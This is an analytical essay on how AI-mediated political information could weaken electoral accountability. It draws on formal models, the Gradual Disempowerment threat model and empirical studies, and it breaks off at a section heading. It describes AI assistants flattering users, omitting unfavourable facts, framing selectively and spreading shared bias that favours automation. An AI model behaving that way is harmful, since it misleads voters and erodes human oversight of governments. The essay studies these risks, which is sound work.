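# Whether elections can still correct a loss of human influence when voters learn about policy through AI

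## How elections correct governments, and the claim that AI weakens this

Elections are the main formal way citizens of a democracy control their government. Citizens see some of what the government has done, judge it, and vote to keep or replace it at the next election. Officials who want to stay in office anticipate this judgement and adjust what they do. This cycle is an electoral feedback loop.

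Some voters now ask chatbots about politics, or read only the AI summary at the top of a search page. Both are forms of AI mediation, in which an AI system selects, summarises or frames political information before it reaches the voter. Campaigns can use the same technology to persuade voters. The claim is that AI mediation and AI persuasion weaken the feedback loop even if nobody spreads falsehoods, and that people thereby lose some of their influence over the state and, through it, over the economy and culture.

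Political theorists have more than one account of why elections should make governments serve the public. *Elections and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 1999) describes a "mandate" view, in which parties make proposals during the campaign and citizens choose the ones they want carried out. In the feedback loop, voters instead judge the government's record. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) gives a reason to prefer this approach, which is that nothing binds candidates to their promises. Once in office, politicians have preferences of their own, and voters give them a reason to carry out their platforms by rewarding results rather than the platforms themselves.

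### The loop in five links

Road repair is a convenient example because almost everyone has an opinion about potholes and two researchers have traced how potholes affected votes in San Diego.

1. **Government acts.** The city resurfaces a street, or leaves it alone for another year.
2. **Information reaches voters.** Residents drive over the hole, hear a neighbour complain, or read in the local press that the streets are getting worse.
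3. **Voters judge.** They decide whether the road is worse than it ought to be and whether the mayor is to blame for it.
4. **Votes are cast and election officials count them.** Thousands of separate judgements become one total.
5. **Officeholders respond or lose office.** A mayor who fears the total sends out a repair crew. One who ignores it may have a successor.

Burnett and Kogan (2017), in *The Politics of Potholes*, tested whether San Diego voters punished incumbents for bad roads. Dillon (2015), in *San Diego's streets are bad and have been bad for a while*, reported the result for the local newsroom whose reporting had supplied the complaint data. Each pothole complaint in a precinct during the six months before an election lowered the incumbent's vote share there by an average of 0.2 percentage points, so five complaints lowered it by about one point. The effect is real but small.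 All three incumbents in the study won comfortably while the roads were deteriorating fast, and as of 2015 no sitting mayor or council member had lost an election in the city since 1991. Politicians still behaved as if potholes mattered, and Dillon mentions a mayoral candidate who filled one himself for the cameras.

The third link can fail even when the second works. In San Diego the city alone was responsible for the roads, and voters knew whom to blame. In the United Kingdom, different bodies maintain different roads, and councils are not entirely free to raise and spend money. PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* suggests that this may be why British attempts to find a similar penalty for poorly performing councils often fail. A driver there notices bad roads just as readily, but she can't easily tell whom to hold responsible.

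Potholes are also unusually easy to notice, because drivers feel them without needing a journalist or chatbot to report them. The effects of a pension reform or a trade agreement come late and are hard to separate from other changes, and most voters learn of them from someone else's account. For such policies, the second and third links depend heavily on the source of that account, which can now be an AI.

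### Sanctioning and selection

Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter from a 1999 book, defines one person as accountable to another if both understand that the first should act on the second's behalf, and if the second can reward or punish the first for how she does it. In this sense, employees are accountable to their employers and elected politicians to their voters, though a politician acts for many voters at once, who may want different things. The chapter's subtitle, "Selecting Good Types versus Sanctioning Poor Performance", contrasts two functions of elections.

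Sanctioning works through fear of losing office. In Ferejohn's classic model, a politician takes office and learns how favourable conditions are, say on a scale from 0 (a slump) to 1 (a boom). She then decides how much effort to make. The voter receives effort multiplied by conditions and sees only that product, so he can't tell whether a bad result comes from laziness or bad luck. The best he can do is set a minimum result and re-elect her if she achieves it.

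Suppose that conditions are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that the politician will put in up to 0.8 units of effort to stay in office. If the voter sets the bar at 0.4, the politician needs an effort of 0.4 divided by conditions, so she tries only when conditions are 0.5 or better. Half the time she delivers 0.4, and the other half she does nothing and loses, so the voter gets 0.2 on average. With a bar of 0.6, she tries only when conditions are at least 0.75, and the average falls to 0.15. With a bar of 0.2, she tries more often but delivers less, and the average is again 0.15. The voter's control therefore depends on choosing the bar well, and it is incomplete even then.

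In the classic theory, voters can demand more when office is worth more to its holder, and officials can keep more for themselves when they know more that voters don't. The second point is the closest the theory comes to the worry about AI, but Ferejohn's voter, who doesn't know what the politician did, still observes the result without error. A voter who hears about results from an AI system may have an inaccurate view of those too.

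Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a flaw in Ferejohn's original solution, which had the voter keep the same target over time. The voter does better with targets that grow more lenient, because these draw more effort out of the politician early on. The correction changes the best target but not the basic mechanism, in which voters set a target for results and a politician who wants to stay in office tries to meet it.

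In Ferejohn's model, voters lose all control over the incumbent if each cares only about his own share of what government produces and sets a bar for that share. The incumbent needs a bare majority, so she satisfies only the voters who demand least. Any voter she leaves out would have done better to ask for a little less, so voters undercut each other until all of them demand nothing. They regain control if they judge by a common measure, such as how the country as a whole is doing, which political scientists call sociotropic voting. Control disappears entirely only because the model is so simple, and Ferejohn cites evidence that many real voters do judge by the national picture. But the direction of the effect still matters for AI. Suppose assistants answered every question about the government's record with accurate facts about what it did for the person asking, and left out how everyone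 else fared. If voters then judged more by their own share, officials would find it easier to play them off against each other, and fact-checkers would have no errors to correct.

Elections also work through selection. Politicians vary in ability and in how far they share the voters' aims, and an election lets voters keep the good ones. (In Ferejohn's model all politicians are alike, so there is nothing to select.) In *Accountability and Information in Elections*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) studied the two functions together and found that they can interfere with each other. Voters see outcomes, which depend on both ability and effort. Suppose a politician has to monitor the bureaucracy. Extra monitoring adds little if the politician has good relations with the bureaucracy, which then does decent work anyway, but it helps a lot if relations are poor. If fear of the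 voters makes both kinds of politician monitor hard, their results are similar and voters learn less about which is which. Harder work makes the difference easier to see when effort and ability reinforce each other, as when a politician designs an ambitious reform that only a cooperative bureaucracy will carry out.

In their model, two societies with identical institutions can also end up with different levels of political effort, because what voters can learn depends on how politicians behave, and politicians act on what they expect of voters. A country's election law is therefore a poor guide to how well its elections correct its government.

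Better-informed voters do not always get better government. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* argues that politicians change their policies when voters' information changes, and that the new policies are sometimes worse for voters or leave them with less to go on when they next choose. An AI assistant's effect on what people know is therefore not enough to predict whether policy will get better or worse. The claim about the feedback loop concerns only how well votes reflect what government has done.

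### Gradual disempowerment, and where voting stands in it

The larger fear behind the claim comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose control gradually, without the sudden event, such as a deliberate attack or an AI system seizing power, that most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve. In this account, AI systems become cheaper and better than people at one task after another, and firms, governments and media adopt them to keep up with rivals. The economy, the culture and the state come to depend less and less on people and to produce less of what people want. Change in one of these areas makes change in the others easier. For instance, a company that grows rich on automation can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits to automation. The paper argues that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources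 or influence outcomes, and possibly even to sustain themselves.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and applies the word to governments and markets as well as to AI. It describes two ways that societal systems stay aligned. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for people. A state depends on them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, where they can refuse orders, so it has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper gives oil-rich "rentier" states as an example of what can happen when this need weakens. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to answer to its citizens, and one that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

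Kulveit and colleagues give voting surprisingly little space. They write that liberal democracies have explicit feedback loops, through elections and other channels for public input, which "ostensibly" align the state with the will of the people, but that the implicit pressures "may be even more significant". In an appendix entry on how culture affects states, which doesn't mention AI, they write that public opinion, shaped by cultural trends, directly affects how people vote and who leads them. They add that this influence can include outright misinformation or "simply polarising narratives" that break up a shared sense of reality. The second possibility matters here because a narrative can polarise without being false.

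"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses AI as a source of news in a passage on culture, which imagines people relying on AI systems for "news, analysis, and entertainment content". The paper calls this sort of outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but raises the worry that people would become less able to steer how their culture develops. It doesn't extend this worry to how people vote. It comes closest when it warns that giving citizens more power over the state would leave the state more exposed to a culture that has itself drifted. It also suggests tracking how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, without proposing a method, and raises the possibility that elections continue while real decisions are made elsewhere.

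Kulveit and colleagues give the parts of an argument about voters informed by AI but don't combine them. They don't say what an AI system would have to do to a voter's picture of the government for her vote to carry less information, or how many voters it would have to reach. Their paper therefore can't fairly be cited as showing that AI weakens elections.

The premise that societal systems are at present "fairly aligned" with what people want is also open to doubt. The paper qualifies it in a footnote but hardly defends it. In San Diego, bad roads reduced incumbents' vote share by a point in some places, and none of them lost. Someone who looks at that result may think that elections contributed only modestly to this alignment to begin with, in which case AI has less to take away.

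### The claim as a chain of premises

Judging the argument requires writing out its five missing steps, each of which can be tested.

1. **Many voters rely on AI for political information.** Surveys and usage data bear on this directly. The figure that counts is the share of the electorate whose political information passes through AI, and this may be far smaller than the share who have ever used a chatbot.

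2. **AI changes what these voters learn.** The comparison has to be with whatever they would have read or watched otherwise, which might have been a good newspaper, a partisan one or nothing at all. Researchers can assign people at random to a chatbot or to their usual sources and compare what they know afterwards. For campaigns, the equivalent test is whether AI-written persuasion moves people more than the ordinary kind.

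3. **The changes do not cancel out.** If one voter's assistant flatters the mayor slightly and another's is slightly unfair to her, the errors largely vanish in a count of a hundred thousand votes. An error that pushes many voters the same way survives the count. Shared errors seem plausible when a handful of companies supply the systems that everyone uses, but this is a guess until someone puts the same questions to several systems and checks whether their mistakes agree.

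4. **The change blunts voters' judgement of government.** Their verdict moves less than it used to when real performance gets better or worse. This doesn't follow from the third premise. Suppose that AI systems made every government look two points better than it is, whatever its record: the bias would be shared and might decide a close race, yet a good government would still beat a bad one by the same margin as before. To test for blunting, an experimenter has to vary the record itself and see how far the verdicts move with it.

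5. **Nothing else corrects it.** Voters still have newspapers, opposition parties, neighbours and their own experience of the roads. This premise is the hardest to test, because it is a claim about everything outside the chatbot, and the best evidence would be a run of real elections in places where AI use grew at different speeds.

The fourth premise could fail in the opposite direction, because AI might sharpen voters' judgement. An assistant that tells a British driver which authority maintains her street, and how much money it had to spend, would repair the link that is broken there. Any test of the claim has to allow for this possibility. It also has to measure more than whether voters have become harder or easier on incumbents, since Ashworth and colleagues show that voters may rationally apply a more lenient standard to politicians who are working harder.

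The argument also needs all of its premises to be true. If a reader gives each one a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all of them are true is about a third. Most of the premises can be partly true, so AI may well weaken voters' ability to correct governments only slightly, in some elections, and mainly on policies that voters can't see for themselves.

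Even if every step in this chain held, it would show only that elections, one explicit mechanism of human influence, had become less sensitive. The permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear also requires that states stop needing their citizens' work and taxes, and that voters fail to notice the damage and repair it while they still can.

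## Telling a weakened electoral channel apart from disinformation

An election can reflect a government's record inaccurately even when nobody has lied about it. This loss of accuracy is channel degradation, and it is easy to confuse with disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. The difference matters because fact-checkers, platforms and prosecutors can act against a lie, but can do little when every sentence a voter reads is correct.

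Most cases can be told apart by asking whether the problem would remain if every statement voters received were true. If it would, the case counts as a weakened electoral channel.

### What passes the test

In January 2024, a few days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received a phone call in which a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. The callers had also faked the caller ID of a local political official. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, uses the case as an example of how cheap such deception has become. There would have been no call without the falsehoods, so this was disinformation rather than a weakened electoral channel.

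Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant how her mayor has done. An answer that lists the forty streets the city resurfaced but leaves out the shortfall in its pension fund is an example of omission. An answer that correctly reports that unemployment fell by one point, without adding that it fell by two in every neighbouring city, is an example of framing.

A check for false statements can also miss false certainty. Suppose burglaries did fall after the mayor hired more police officers, but criminologists can't tell whether the officers had anything to do with it. An assistant that states the sequence without mentioning this doubt gives her credit that the evidence doesn't support. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three AI models on the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands and found particular failures where the evidence was inconclusive.

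An AI can also flatter people with true statements. If it accurately lists the mayor's failures for a resident who begins by complaining about her, and her successes for an admirer, neither learns much that might change their mind.

A shared source makes all of these faults worse, because errors that voters have in common don't cancel out when votes are counted. If a hundred thousand voters ask the same assistant and its answer leaves out the pension fund, they all miss it.

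The test has to apply to each sentence separately. If it also covered what the answer as a whole implies, a list of resurfaced streets could be called false for implying that nothing important is missing. Almost any bad summary would then count as a falsehood, and the test would no longer separate a weakened electoral channel from disinformation. The test also ignores intent, so the two categories overlap. A campaign that picks true facts in order to mislead is spreading disinformation by the usual definition, but its work passes the test because a fact-checker would find no sentence to correct.

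*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which selective truth harms every voter, even though they all respond to it sensibly. Three voters decide by majority whether to adopt a proposal that would give one of them a gain of 1.1 and each of the other two a loss of 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner. If they know nothing more, each expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If they knew who the winner was, the two losers would vote it down.

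A politician who wants the proposal adopted can commission a study that identifies only one of the two losers. The other two voters then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so they vote yes. The proposal passes whichever loser the study names, even though each voter could expect to lose 0.3 from it before the study. The study contains no false statement, and the voters know exactly how the politician designed it. These voters are judging a proposal, whereas voters in the electoral feedback loop judge a record, but the example shows that accurate information and flawless reasoning don't guarantee a good result.

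### A model of bias and responsiveness

Some of these faults change who governs, while others change only the margin of victory. A toy model with invented numbers shows the difference.

Let θ be the government's real performance, measured so that a government below zero deserves to lose. Each voter perceives

x = gθ + b + noise

and votes against the government if x is below zero. The noise differs from voter to voter and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responsiveness, g, is how far a voter's perception moves when real performance changes by one unit. Shared bias, b, pushes everyone's perception the same way, and a positive b flatters the government.

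In a large electorate, the share voting against the government is Φ(−gθ − b), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This share exceeds half only if gθ + b is negative, so the government falls only if θ is below −b/g. The table applies the formula to a mildly bad government, with θ = −0.2.

| Responsiveness and bias | Vote against when θ = −0.2 | Government falls if θ is below |
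|---|---|---|
| g = 1, b = 0 | 57.9% | 0 |
| g = 1, b = 0.1 | 54.0% | −0.1 |
| g = 0.25, b = 0 | 52.0% | 0 |
| g = 0.25, b = 0.1 | 48.0% | −0.4 |

Independent noise doesn't appear in the last column. Doubling it in the first row would cut the vote against from 57.9% to 54.0%, and the government would still lose. Low responsiveness or bias alone also leaves the result unchanged. The government survives only when the two combine, because low responsiveness magnifies any bias. A b of 0.1 protects governments down to −0.1 when g is 1, and down to −0.4 when g is 0.25.

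Low responsiveness does harm even without a biased AI system. Every election has influences that push voters in the same direction, such as a scandal or a likeable challenger. Suppose that b averages zero but varies from one election to the next with a standard deviation of 0.1. The government with θ = −0.2 then survives about 2% of the time if g is 1, and about 31% of the time if g is 0.25. Officials would notice the difference before any election. If a government at θ = 0 lets its performance slip by 0.1, it loses four points of the vote when g is 1 but only one point when g is 0.25, so it has much less reason to make the effort that the voters in Ferejohn's model try to induce.

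Flattery mostly lowers g. If an assistant makes the mayor's critics more critical and her admirers more admiring, the two effects can cancel out in the vote count and leave b near zero, but voters' verdicts then depend more on what they already thought of her and less on what she did. An assistant that omits the same bad news for everyone raises b, and it also lowers g if it omits more when there is more bad news to report.

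The model has so far treated all voters alike, but in practice only some get their political information through AI. Their share of the electorate is the reach, m. Suppose that these voters have g = 0.25 and b = 0.1 and that everyone else has g = 1 and b = 0. With θ still at −0.2, the vote against the government is 56.9% at a reach of 10%, 53.0% at 50%, and about 50% at 80%, so the bad government is safe only once roughly four in five voters depend on AI. Reach in surveys is well below that. *Polistemics* cites an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election, which in this model would reduce the opposition's vote by a little over one percentage point.

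At a reach of 80%, the fifth of voters who don't rely on AI supply half of the electorate's total responsiveness. The threshold a government has to fall below therefore moves slowly at first, to −0.08 at a reach of 50%, and then quickly, to −0.2 at 80% and −0.4 when everyone depends on AI. An early study that found little effect on election results would not show that a later increase in reach was safe.

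The values of g and b are the weak point of this argument. In a 2024 preprint, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned that even weak biases in widely used models could shift political beliefs across a population. They also reported that chatbots in ordinary use tended to give carefully balanced answers and seemed less opinionated than multiple-choice tests had suggested. Such chatbots might give voters accurate, balanced information they would otherwise lack, which would raise g.

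And a g of 1 is a generous assumption about the alternative. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares chatbots with voting advice applications, the questionnaire tools that match a voter's views to parties' positions, and argues that chatbots are more likely to reach people who know little about politics. Suppose that half the electorate starts with g = 0.1 and b = 0, and that AI gives these voters g = 0.25 and b = 0.1, while the other half keeps g = 1. They have become more responsive. Yet the vote against our mildly bad government falls from 54.4% to 53.0%, because the new bias outweighs the extra attention. Only when θ drops below about −0.67 does the government do worse than it would have done without AI. A researcher who measured only g would report an improvement, and one who measured only b would report harm. (The bias need not favour the government, of course. In *Hi Gemini*,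 the chatbot's recommendations leaned towards one opposition party, the AfD, and against smaller ones.)

### Why a few sources are easier to silence than many

The toy model takes b as given. Besley and Prat (2006) explain in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* how a government might produce it on purpose by paying the press to keep quiet. They extend Ferejohn's model of elections with media outlets that can either report what they know about the incumbent or accept a reward for silence. Outlets can't fabricate news, so the government can influence what voters hear only by suppressing true stories. A captured press in this model publishes nothing false, so it is a clear example of a problem that passes the test.

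Competition between outlets makes silence expensive. If nine newspapers out of ten agree to bury a scandal, the tenth can print it and win the whole audience. The government therefore has to pay each newspaper the amount, a, that it would earn as the only one with the story. Passing benefits to a newspaper is also difficult, for example because it risks prosecution, so a benefit worth a to the newspaper costs the government τa, where τ measures that difficulty. Silencing n outlets costs nτa. If staying in office is worth r, the government buys the press when nτa is less than r, or when n is less than r/(τa).

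Suppose r = 10, a = 2 and τ = 1.5, so that each newspaper costs the government 3 to buy. If there are three newspapers, the government buys them all for 9. If there are four, buying them all would cost 12, which is more than office is worth. The government then buys none and the press stays free, because in this model one honest newspaper is enough to inform every voter.

Besley and Prat checked whether data from 88 countries fitted the theory. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five newspapers held more than three quarters of the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3. They call this evidence crude and don't claim that it shows cause. Long tenure could also lead to state ownership, because rulers who stay for decades have time to acquire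 newspapers.

If most people learned about politics from three or four AI companies, n in the model would be small and buying their silence would cost little. τ might also be low, because Besley and Prat expect outlets to be easier to influence when their owners have other business with the state. Their example is the FIAT group, which controlled two of Italy's top three newspapers while its car business stood to gain from import limits and road building. An AI company that sells to public agencies, or needs their permission for data centres, would be in a similar position.

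But unlike a newspaper, an assistant mostly passes on what others have found out, so a government that silenced every assistant would still face the reporters. How much the government gained would depend on how many voters had stopped following any other source, so m matters here too.

Competition between assistants may also protect voters less than competition between newspapers. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier draft of the same group's paper, contrasts public errors with private ones. When a newspaper gets something wrong, its rivals can point this out publicly, but people don't see the answers a chatbot gives to others. If that is right, an assistant that told its users about the scandal might win few users from its rivals, because those users would never learn what they had missed. The assistant would then gain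 less by reporting the scandal, so a government could offer it less to stay silent. Besley and Prat don't consider this case, though it follows from their reasoning.

AI could also make newspapers cheaper to silence, even if their number stays the same. If people read a summary instead of visiting a newspaper's site, the newspaper earns less from a scoop. In Besley and Prat's model, this lowers a, which makes the newspaper cheaper to buy off. A poorer newspaper also has fewer reporters to find the scandal. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict that economic trends in media and technology will further weaken already weak sources of trustworthy information.

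Companies that train their assistants to be cautious about the same topics will produce the same gaps, even if no government pays them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of AI writing help in the Swedish election, notes that differences in how models treat political issues often come from safety policies rather than ideology. Adding more providers might not solve this. Besley and Prat point to research in which more independent outlets can mean more bias when readers want their views confirmed. A market with many assistants competing to please their users could have less shared bias than a small market, but more flattery.

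In theory, private answers from a common source can lead a large electorate to choose the wrong policy. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, start from a version of the Condorcet jury theorem in which a large electorate chooses the policy it would have chosen if fully informed, even though each voter knows only a little. They then let an outsider send voters extra messages. In a large electorate, public messages don't change the outcome, and neither do private messages whose errors are independent. But private messages that are correlated with each other can produce any outcome, including the wrong policy every time.

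In their construction, every voter usually gets a correct message about which policy is better. Occasionally, almost everyone gets an empty message and a few get one that points the wrong way. A strategic voter reasons that her vote matters only if the result is a tie, and that ties are more likely when other voters know little. She concludes that if her vote matters, she is probably in the rare bad case, so she reads her message as meaning the opposite. When most voters do this in the usual case too, the majority picks the wrong policy.

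Few voters think like this. Heese and Lauermann give a numerical example in which the method still works when a large share of voters follow their own judgement, but this shows only that the outcome is possible, not that it is likely. The occasional wrong messages would also count as false statements under the test. The distinction between kinds of information does carry over to AI. An electorate can more easily absorb a mistake that everyone can see, or that each person makes separately, than one that many people receive privately from the same source.

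### When the bias favours the drift itself

A fixed bias gives every government the same advantage. The worst case for the larger argument about human influence is a bias that grows as the problem voters are supposed to correct gets worse.

Suppose a government replaces its benefits caseworkers with an automated system, and someone asks an AI assistant how the reform went. The assistant correctly answers that waiting times fell by a third and that costs fell too. It doesn't mention that claimants who think the system has made a mistake can no longer find an official with the power to overrule it. This omission need not be deliberate, since there are official figures for the savings but probably none for the loss of control over decisions.

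In the toy model, let d be the amount of drift a government has allowed, and suppose drift is the only flaw in its record, so θ = −d. Suppose also that each unit of drift makes the government look better by k, so b = kd. Voters then perceive (k − g)d plus noise. If k is greater than g, the government becomes more popular as the drift gets worse.

With g = 0.25 and k = 0.5, the vote against the government is 48.0% at a drift of 0.2 and falls to 46.0% at a drift of 0.4. If g were 1, the same k would leave the feedback loop working, and the vote against would rise from 54.0% to 57.9%. Low responsiveness is therefore more dangerous here than elsewhere, because it reduces the punishment for a bad record and, beyond a certain point, turns it into a reward, so the government learns from its election results to do more of the same.

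Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue in their March draft that ideological control can keep citizens from recognising that their power is eroding. They also cite research finding that AI models reflect the ideological commitments of their creators. This makes a bias towards automation conceivable, but it doesn't establish that one exists, let alone that k exceeds g. An assistant could just as easily repeat warnings about automated government, since journalists and academics have written many of them.

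### How acceptable answers can add up to harm

In their March draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues place such problems in a wider account of how institutions handle information, which they divide into three stages. At the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, commenting on proposed rules, going to court or protesting. At the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn these into decisions. At the feedback stage, institutions tell the public what they decided and why, in a form that people can understand, challenge and use the next time they take part. Good government needs each stage to affect the next, and the draft argues that AI can weaken these connections.

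Their central point is that AI can weaken the electoral channel through outputs that are each acceptable. Suppose an agency asks for public comments and checks that each one comes from a real person. Its staff have always taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender knows and cares about the subject. That inference is no longer safe once most people use AI to write their letters. Even with real commenters and no false statements, the agency misreads the public because its staff still judge letters as if writing well took effort.

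Making each answer safer may not help. The draft argues that training models to be helpful and inoffensive also narrows the range of ideas they express. When many people rely on a few similar models, they hear fewer ways of describing a problem, and their agreement may reflect the models' defaults more than shared evidence. A company could check every answer individually and approve them all without noticing this narrowing.

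AI can flood a public comment process with a million letters, but it can't do the same to a vote count because each voter still has one ballot. The damage has to happen before anyone votes, mainly at the feedback stage, when voters find out what the government did. This corresponds to the second and third links of the electoral feedback loop. Officials can count the votes honestly, and the result can still reflect judgements that have little to do with the government's record.

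The March draft argues from mechanisms, examples and other people's experiments, and doesn't estimate how far AI has changed the result of any election. The authors also concede that institutions were unequal and imperfect long before AI, and that the same fall in costs could make new forms of participation possible. For the claim about elections, the draft provides a reason to look for harm in the combined effect of many AI answers, since checking them individually would not find it.

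### Disinformation as one cause of a weaker channel

One could object that the distinction is artificial, since disinformation at scale also makes votes a worse record of what government has done. A model by Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024) supports this objection. In it, candidates manipulate public signals about how much good they would do, and some voters naively ignore the manipulation. Voters end up with worse candidates, and political attitudes move further apart. If enough people believe a false story about the budget, their votes respond less to the real budget, which is a fall in g like any other.

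Some cases are mixed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an "epistemic flood", in which people produce political content faster than journalists and public bodies can check it. They stress that the flood "need not consist of deceptive content". A thousand plausible, harmless reports take as long to verify as a thousand fakes, and checking either leaves reporters less time for the pension fund.

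The objection is correct, so disinformation is one cause of a weakened electoral channel rather than a rival problem. The distinction that matters is between damage that perfect fact-checking would repair and damage that would remain. Only the damage that would remain is relevant to the claim that AI can weaken elections even if nobody spreads falsehoods. A case like the New Hampshire robocall is evidence that AI can harm an election, but it doesn't support that claim.

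An experiment could separate the effect of falsehoods from that of selection and framing. Researchers would show people the records of several governments, some good and some bad, and measure g, how far their verdicts moved with the record. One group would read an assistant's summaries as written, a second would read the same summaries with every false sentence corrected, and a third would read the full record. Suppose g were 0.25 in the first group, 0.4 in the second and 1 in the third. Falsehoods would then account for 0.15 of the 0.75 loss, and selection and framing for the other 0.6. This comparison would miss the damage done by earlier fakes that had taught people to distrust all political news. Those people would respond weakly in all three groups, even to the full record, and researchers could detect that only by comparing them with people who had seen fewer fakes.

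## Measuring how well elections corrected governments before AI assistants

Showing that AI has weakened the electoral feedback loop requires knowing how well the loop worked before. In the toy model, voters without AI had a responsiveness (g) of 1. That was a generous assumption, and political scientists disagree about how far below 1 real voters are.

### Why voters may sensibly learn little

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a person may sensibly stay uninformed about politics when learning takes more time and effort than it is worth to her, which is known as rational ignorance. Suppose a better mayor would be worth $1,000 to a resident, and her vote has a one in 50,000 chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth at most two cents to her, and the evening she would spend reading the city budget is worth much more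 than that.

The calculation changes if she also cares about her neighbours. In a city of 300,000 people who would each gain as much as she would, the better mayor is worth $300 million, and a one in 50,000 chance of electing that mayor is worth $6,000. Others follow politics because they enjoy it. The argument therefore implies that people will want less political information than would be good for them collectively, but not that they will want none.

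In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2008) argue that newspaper readers have little reason to pay for political coverage, because when informed voters make a politician work harder, their uninformed neighbours benefit too. They suggest that most people don't look for news about local politics but pick it up while reading for other reasons.

An AI assistant cuts the time needed to get an answer to a few seconds. But the answer is still worth just two cents to a voter who thinks only of herself, so she has little reason to check it. If Downs is right, AI could lead people to ask more questions about politics without making them any more careful about what they are told.

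### Newspapers and members of Congress

People who care about politics read more political news, so simply comparing well-informed and badly informed places can't isolate the effect of the news. Snyder and Strömberg instead used differences in how closely newspaper markets happen to match congressional districts. Newspapers sell around cities, while district boundaries follow population counts, court rulings and party interests. A newspaper covers a representative more if more of its readers live in that representative's district.

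In one district in north-west Missouri, people in the north mostly read the *St. Joseph News-Press*, which had 93% of its readers in the district, while people in the south read *The Kansas City Star*, which had 18%. The southerners could therefore expect to read much less about their shared representative. Snyder and Strömberg scored each place from 0 to 1 by taking the share of each newspaper's readers who live in the district and averaging it over the newspapers sold in that place, weighted by their sales there.

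The table shows their estimates for a move from 0 to 1. Few districts differ that much, so the last column scales the estimates down to a move of 0.24, one standard deviation across districts.

| Outcome | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Score rises by 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about the representative, per newspaper per year | about 50 more | about 12 more |
| Voters who can name a House candidate | about 28 points more | about 7 points more |
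| Representative's appearances as a witness at hearings | 46% more | about 10% more |
| Gap between the two parties' voting records | 25% smaller | about 6% smaller |
| Federal spending per person | 10% more | about 2% more |

Voters in places with high scores were no better at naming a senator or saying which party controlled the House. This suggests that coverage of the representative, rather than a general interest in politics, made the difference. The estimates for voters' knowledge held up when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at changes that followed the redrawing of district boundaries. The estimate for spending, however, fell to between 3% and 5% and was barely distinguishable from zero. They attributed this to the slowness of federal budgets.

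The spending result is also ambiguous as evidence of good government. Extra money for one district comes from taxpayers everywhere, and in Ferejohn's model, voters can lose control of a politician when each group judges her by its own share. But the study does show that representatives work harder for voters who can see what they are doing.

Incumbents in well-covered places also did about one percentage point better at the polls. Coverage therefore changed how representatives behaved without causing more of them to lose. Measuring the feedback loop by counting defeated politicians would have missed this effect, because politicians can adjust before voters have reason to punish them.

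### Audits and local radio in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government then published a summary and sent it to the media. In one town in Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

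In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared 205 municipalities that the auditors visited before the October 2004 elections with 168 visited afterwards. All had first-term mayors eligible for re-election. A lottery set the order of the audits, so only chance determined which voters could learn the results before they voted.

On average, the re-election rate was 3.6 percentage points lower in places with an early audit, a difference well within the margin of error. But this average combined two opposite effects. About 53% of mayors won another term where an early audit found no corruption, compared with about 20% where it found three violations. Among mayors whose audits came too late for voters to use, the re-election rate stayed near 40% almost regardless of what the auditors found.

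In the toy model's terms, the early audits changed responsiveness (g) much more than shared bias (b). A study that reported only AI's average effect on support for incumbents could miss an equally large change in responsiveness.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. That estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level and leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

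Local radio seems to have made voters respond more strongly. In towns with one station where auditors found two violations, an early audit reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while in towns with local radio where auditors found no violations, it raised that chance by 17 points. The lottery didn't assign radio stations, so towns with them may have differed in other ways, although the result held after controlling for education, population and political competition.

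Opposition candidates spread the findings too. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed it on a large television screen in the city centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

### Six trials that found almost nothing

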